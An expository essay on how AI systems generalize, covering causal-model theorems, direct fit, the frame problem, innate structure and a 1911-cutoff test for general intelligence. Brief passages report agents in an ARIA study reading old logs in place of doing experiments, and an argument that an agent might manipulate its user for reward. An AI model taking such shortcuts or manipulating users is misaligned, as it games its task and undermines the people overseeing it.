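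Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on images of digits in which color was the misleading background. The practical version of invariant prediction clearly beat ordinary training with the original numbers, but did about the same with the changed ones. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, using modern networks and altered copies of the training images, did as well as specialized domain generalization methods. Invariant prediction therefore describes well what information varied environments contain, but so far it is a less reliable way to extract that information.

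### Robust agents and causal models

A stable cue is often a cause of the answer, or at least has a fixed causal connection to it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent can be robust without learning about causes. A *causal model* is a diagram of which variables influence which, plus the probabilities for each influence. Unlike a list of correlations, it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. For example, a barometer reading is correlated with rain, but turning the needle by hand doesn't make it rain.

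Their theorem concerns an agent that performs well under a large set of distribution shifts. Each shift is a *local intervention*, which changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, such as setting it to a constant, moving an object two meters to the left or hiding an input. The set also includes every random mixture of these changes. If the agent makes the best decision under every shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. If its decisions are slightly worse, the reconstruction is approximate. It may omit some weak influences, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

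The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, without seeing the sky, and gets a point for having one in the rain or for not having one when it is dry. It should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. Now let someone make it rain with probability *r* and leave the weather alone otherwise. If the natural chance of rain is *p*, the total chance is

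*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*.

If the agent starts taking the umbrella at *r* = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.375. An observer can therefore learn the chance of rain just by watching the agent's choices. Forcing the sky to be cloudy as well would move the tipping point, and the size of the move would show how much clouds increase the chance of rain. Forcing the barometer to read "rain" should not move the tipping point.

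The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its success. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and labeling a photograph doesn't change the animal. But a robot that moves a cup changes its surroundings, so the theorem doesn't cover most robots and game-playing agents.
- At least some shifts change which decision is best. Otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
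- The agent has a good policy for each particular shift, as if someone had told it what had changed. This is much easier than noticing an unannounced change.
- The variables in the model include every common cause of the others, and each has a finite number of values.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable influences others but its effects on the agent's average success exactly cancel.

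Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that under these assumptions an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts. A single dataset, however large, generally isn't enough to tell whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*, because both can produce the same correlations. An agent that has to cope with changes to either variable needs to know which is true, and must get that knowledge from interventions, varied environments or assumptions built into its design.

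The theorem starts from an agent that is already robust and doesn't consider how it became so, so it doesn't show that diverse training produces a causal model. An agent trained in a thousand environments may have learned a rule that works in all of them and fails in the next, as happened with the CoinRun agents when the coin moved. Its training score would look the same whether or not the rule held up in new environments. The theorem also assumes good decisions under *every* mixture of interventions, which is far more than any training set contains or any test could check. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many domains gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but they describe this as speculative, and the theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts that satisfy the same incentive.

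The proof also supports only a limited sense of "learn." It reconstructs the causal model from what the agent would do under a series of shifts, which shows that the agent's behavior as a whole contains the information in that model. The proof doesn't show that the network stores a diagram of causes, or that it could use one for a different task.

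## Can experience teach what is relevant?

If robust agents must in some sense know what causes what, we need to explain where that knowledge comes from. Philosophers and psychologists were debating this long before machine learning existed. Some think a learner needs only enough experience, while others think it also needs a body, built-in knowledge or something to lose. They sometimes argue about different things, because "tracking what is relevant" has at least three meanings.

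### Three senses of relevance

A model tracks *causal relevance* if it relies on what determines the right answer, such as a cow's shape, rather than on the pasture the cow is standing in. Most tests of distribution shift are meant to measure this, but they do so indirectly. A model that passes has a rule that worked after one change in the data but may fail after another.

*Task relevance* depends on the goal. A mug's color doesn't affect how you pour into it, but it matters if someone asks for the red one. No fixed list of good features can therefore capture task relevance. Fewer experiments measure it. Black and colleagues measured it by asking a robot for one of five objects on a counter. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction and found that the robot models carried on with the old task.

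The third sense is *caring* about an outcome. A person notices the smell of smoke because a fire could hurt them. None of the experiments measures this. Langosco and colleagues showed that the CoinRun agent's behavior served the wrong goal, but an agent can run toward a wall or a coin even if neither is good or bad for it. Machines may be unable to care about anything, but that would tell us little about whether they can recognize a cow on a beach.

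### Dense sampling

In *Direct-fit to nature*, the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the boldest case for experience. They distinguish *interpolation*, predicting new cases within the range of past ones, from *extrapolation*, predicting cases beyond that range. Neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, so Hasson and colleagues propose widening the range of experience until little falls outside it.

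Hasson and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range very well but failed outside it, where the sine formula would still have worked. They then kept the sine wave in the middle, replaced the rest with an arbitrary wandering line, and trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. Now it predicted new points across the whole range, while the sine formula would have been wrong outside the middle. Hasson and colleagues think the real world is more like the second curve, too complicated for a simple rule but regular enough to fit. They call this kind of learning *direct fit*, and argue that brains do it too.

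The main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it could tell apart people who were not in the training set. The same network trained only on Western faces would do badly on East Asian ones, because those would lie outside the range of its training data.

Direct fit doesn't require a model to find the underlying law, and the model often won't find it. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper account of reporting in *Nature*, describes how the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about orbits, but it came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and all of these laws were wrong.

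The usual objection is that rare cases never run out. Suppose that the *k*-th most common situation occurs with probability

1 / [*k*(*k* + 1)],

so that the commonest accounts for half of all cases, the next for a sixth and the next for a twelfth. After *n* observations, the chance that the next situation is entirely new is roughly 0.89/√*n*. After a million observations that is about 0.09%, which sounds small. But a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would still meet about nine new situations a day, and getting that down to one would take almost 80 times as much experience.

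Many of the new situations would be harmless. FaceNet, for example, handles each new face by interpolation. Problems arise with cases that are unlike the others, as doodles were for Kempf and colleagues' models. For a self-driving car, the rare cases include some in which people get hurt. Hasson and colleagues accept that drastic departures from the familiar world would cause failure, and hope that people seldom encounter them.

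They also list five conditions for direct fit to work. The world must have structure, the learner must sample it densely and widely, and the network needs enough capacity, some protection against memorizing noise, and the right *objective*, the quantity that training improves. The last condition limits what experience can teach. A network could learn to sort a set of faces by identity, age, eye color or number of freckles, and more faces won't settle which of these matters. On this account, experience teaches a learner how to do a task that the objective has already defined.

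People's experience may also be less dense than the argument needs. Hasson and colleagues suggest that a person may see thousands of examples of many everyday categories in a year, but head cameras show toddlers repeatedly seeing the same few objects, and newborn chicks managed with only one object. Hasson and colleagues can answer that evolution is an earlier round of fitting, which shapes the brain before the animal has seen anything. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the useful experience was never the animal's own, so engineers can't reproduce it just by letting a robot see and do what a child does.

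### General-purpose faculties

The philosopher Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, defends a more moderate view. Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience, and nativists hold that much of it is innate. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist, summarized the dispute in a formula,

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*),

where *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus takes empiricists to set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to almost nothing. Buckner replies that hardly anyone has believed this. Even the behaviorists, who explained behavior by simple association, assumed innate drives, senses and reflexes.

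Buckner's *moderate empiricism* allows plenty of innate general-purpose machinery, such as attention, memory and imagination, but no innate theories or concepts, such as a built-in grammar. This machinery offers a way around the problem of rare cases, because a learner with a good memory can use something that happened once, and one with imagination can prepare for combinations that have never happened. The Adaptive Agents Team's results fit this view, since their agent needed both a vast range of tasks and a suitable kind of memory to adapt to hidden rules.

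But naming a faculty doesn't explain how it picks out the right things. Buckner acknowledges that critics have long accused empiricists of appealing to magic here, and he looks to neural networks for working mechanisms. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, but it has to learn which parts of the input are relevant. In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, the same attention mechanism could learn to follow either the trigger or the position. It learned to follow the trigger, which is the more general rule, when the training sequences were varied enough.

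The distinction between a faculty and innate knowledge is also unclear. A convolutional network's design could count as a general way of seeing or as built-in knowledge that things don't change when they move.

Buckner proposes settling the question by building some agents with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities to learn it, then comparing them. This is a good idea, but the comparison would need as much care as the CLIP comparison did. If the two kinds of agent also had different training data, the result would be weak evidence about innateness.

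### The frame problem and the need for a stake

The *frame problem* began in 1969 as a puzzle in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to reason about actions, and found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, they had to state that painting a box doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could require nearly 100,000 statements, almost all about facts that an action doesn't change.

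Philosophers took this as a sign of a wider problem of how to know what matters without checking everything. In Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, a robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot, which considers the side effects of its actions, has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls and is starting another proof when the bomb goes off. A third, told to ignore irrelevant side effects, does nothing because it is busy identifying thousands of them to ignore.

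Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI from the 1960s onward, thought that no set of rules could fix this, because a rule about what is relevant needs another rule for when to apply it. He thought people avoid the problem because they have bodies, needs and skills, so they see a chair as something to sit on and never start from a neutral list of facts. Hasson and colleagues borrow a similar idea from the psychologist James Gibson, noting that for a cat the same chair is a step up to the kitchen counter.

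In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argue that relevant things have no property in common, so there can't be a theory of relevance itself. They compare relevance to fitness in biology. The traits that make an animal fit are different in a desert and in the sea, but Darwin could still explain the process that produces fit animals. They suggest that the mind has a corresponding process, *relevance realization*, which constantly balances opposed pressures, such as using what already works and exploring for something better. In 2024 Vervaeke, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and others made the much stronger claim that only living things can do this, because they have to keep themselves alive.

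Calls for embodied AI don't usually go that far. Hasson and colleagues suggest that giving networks bodies would help them learn, partly because a body provides clear feedback, as when someone learning to walk falls over or stays upright.

The obvious reply to Dreyfus is that models trained mostly on text and images judge relevance rather well. They can find the important line in code they have never seen. A chatbot can also explain that the bomb in Dennett's story will come out with the wagon, though this proves little because the story is widely available online. 张 reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan credited it with introducing small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Doing that seems to require some grasp of which ideas bear on the problem.

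Defenders of embodiment can answer that people with bodies wrote the text that models train on. People mostly write down what matters to them, so a model can learn their sense of relevance from the text. This is plausible, but defenders who give this answer give up the claim that the learner itself needs a body.

Having a body isn't enough, either. The models that Xing and colleagues tested had learned from real robots' experience, but they reached for a Coke can when asked to move a spoon. A reward isn't enough either, since the CoinRun agent received one only for coins and still ran past them. A follower of Dreyfus may say that a reward signal isn't a real stake, because nothing happens to the agent if it fails. That may be right about what it takes to care, but they would still have to name a task that an agent can't do without a real stake, and chatbots keep doing tasks that once looked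 like good candidates.

### Built-in structure

Brenden Lake and colleagues gave the best-known argument for prior structure in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One example is the Atari game Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People played well after about two hours of practice, while a network had practiced for about 924. People can also switch at once to a new goal that changes what is relevant on the screen, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the network would need retraining.

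They conclude that machines need "start-up software", including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to build causal models. As Buckner points out, they insist only that a child has this software very early, not that it is innate, so their dispute with moderate empiricists is narrower than it sounds. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, objects instead that deep learning researchers assume all knowledge can be found in patterns of probability in the data. The causal-model theorem supports Pearl's view that such patterns often aren't enough, but it allows an agent to get the rest from interventions or varied environments.

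Since 2017, broad training has produced some of what Lake and colleagues wanted to build in. After practicing on billions of simulated tasks, the Adaptive Agents Team's agent worked out hidden rules about as quickly as people did. Aw and colleagues' network learned simple physics from children's videos, although the researchers designed its training method with some care. So long, varied experience can produce fast learning, but Lake and colleagues could fairly object that a child doesn't need billions of tasks first.

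Built-in knowledge can also be wrong. Buckner recounts that Immanuel Kant thought our innate idea of space and time required absolute simultaneity, in which two events happen at the same time either for everyone or for no one. Einstein, who had been reading the empiricist David Hume, was willing to treat absolute simultaneity as an idea learned from experience that might fail near the speed of light. A machine with Kant's assumption permanently built in would have been right about nearly everything it encountered, but unable to discover special relativity.

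### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose the engineering program closest to open-ended, human-like experience. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that human data is running out and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond them. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Sutton made the same case in a 2025 lecture with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025).

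The program has four parts:

- Agents live in one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of short conversations.
- They act on and observe the world directly, for example by running code or controlling a laboratory's robot arm.
- Their rewards come from measured consequences, such as exam results, and not from a person's opinion of an action before anyone knows how it turned out.
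- They plan with a model of what their actions will do, and may develop ways of reasoning unlike human language.

The third part bears most directly on relevance. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then adjust the reward based on the user's satisfaction. In effect, it has to learn which measurements are relevant to what the user wants.

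Silver and Sutton say much more about the length and source of experience than about its variety, and a long stream of experience can be narrow. An agent that spends a year with one user may learn little beyond that user's habits, like a robot trained on thousands of demonstrations in one kitchen. The agent's own choices narrow the stream further, because it never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Silver and Sutton count on better exploration methods to deal with this. They also point out that real-world trials take time, which they welcome because it could slow runaway progress, but the delay also limits how varied an agent's experience can be.

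An objectively measured reward, like the coin, doesn't remove shortcuts either. A richer environment may even offer more of them. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, asked AI agents to discover the rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, when old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2025 that adjusting the reward by user feedback leaves the main problem unsolved, because a capable agent might do best by manipulating the user. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct a bad reward gradually, before it does much harm, though they admit this isn't guaranteed. Their hope is most reasonable while people can still see what the agent is doing and stop it. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act autonomously, and that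 reasoning unlike ours may be harder to interpret.

### A model that stops in 1911

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. The test is to train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Because the theory can't be in the training data, success would have to come from generalization rather than coverage.

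*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why the test is hard. It distinguishes *deduction*, which draws conclusions from premises, and *induction*, which finds patterns in many cases, from *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something surprising. General relativity couldn't have come from induction, because the only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit.

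There was, however, an old coincidence. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates at

*a* = (*m*_g / *m*_i) · *g*,

where *m*_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, *m*_i is the mass that resists acceleration, and *g* is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown the two masses to be equal to about one part in a billion. Physicists had known of this equality for centuries, and Einstein saw that it was the clue. So this is a test of relevance as much as of physics, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

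Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of such a leap and need world models to ground their symbols in simulated sensation, as Einstein's thought experiments did. One historical case can't establish that, because a machine might make the leap another way.

The test is also not entirely clean, because a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about the crucial clue and Einstein's comments on why it mattered. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light.

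Early attempts show how easily a tester can give the answer away. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly failed. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein toward general relativity, so the model didn't have to work out for itself that this example was relevant.

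Keeping later knowledge out is difficult too. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Despite filtering, the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A modern Claude model also judged its answers during later training, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this kind of training.

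A failure would also be hard to interpret. A 1911 model might fail because it can't generalize or because the scanned text it was trained on is full of errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

Levine and colleagues' own test is more modest but easier to repeat. They took models trained on pre-1931 text, showed them a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, with 100 tries at each problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the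 decoder. It did this by changing only the plus sign to a minus.
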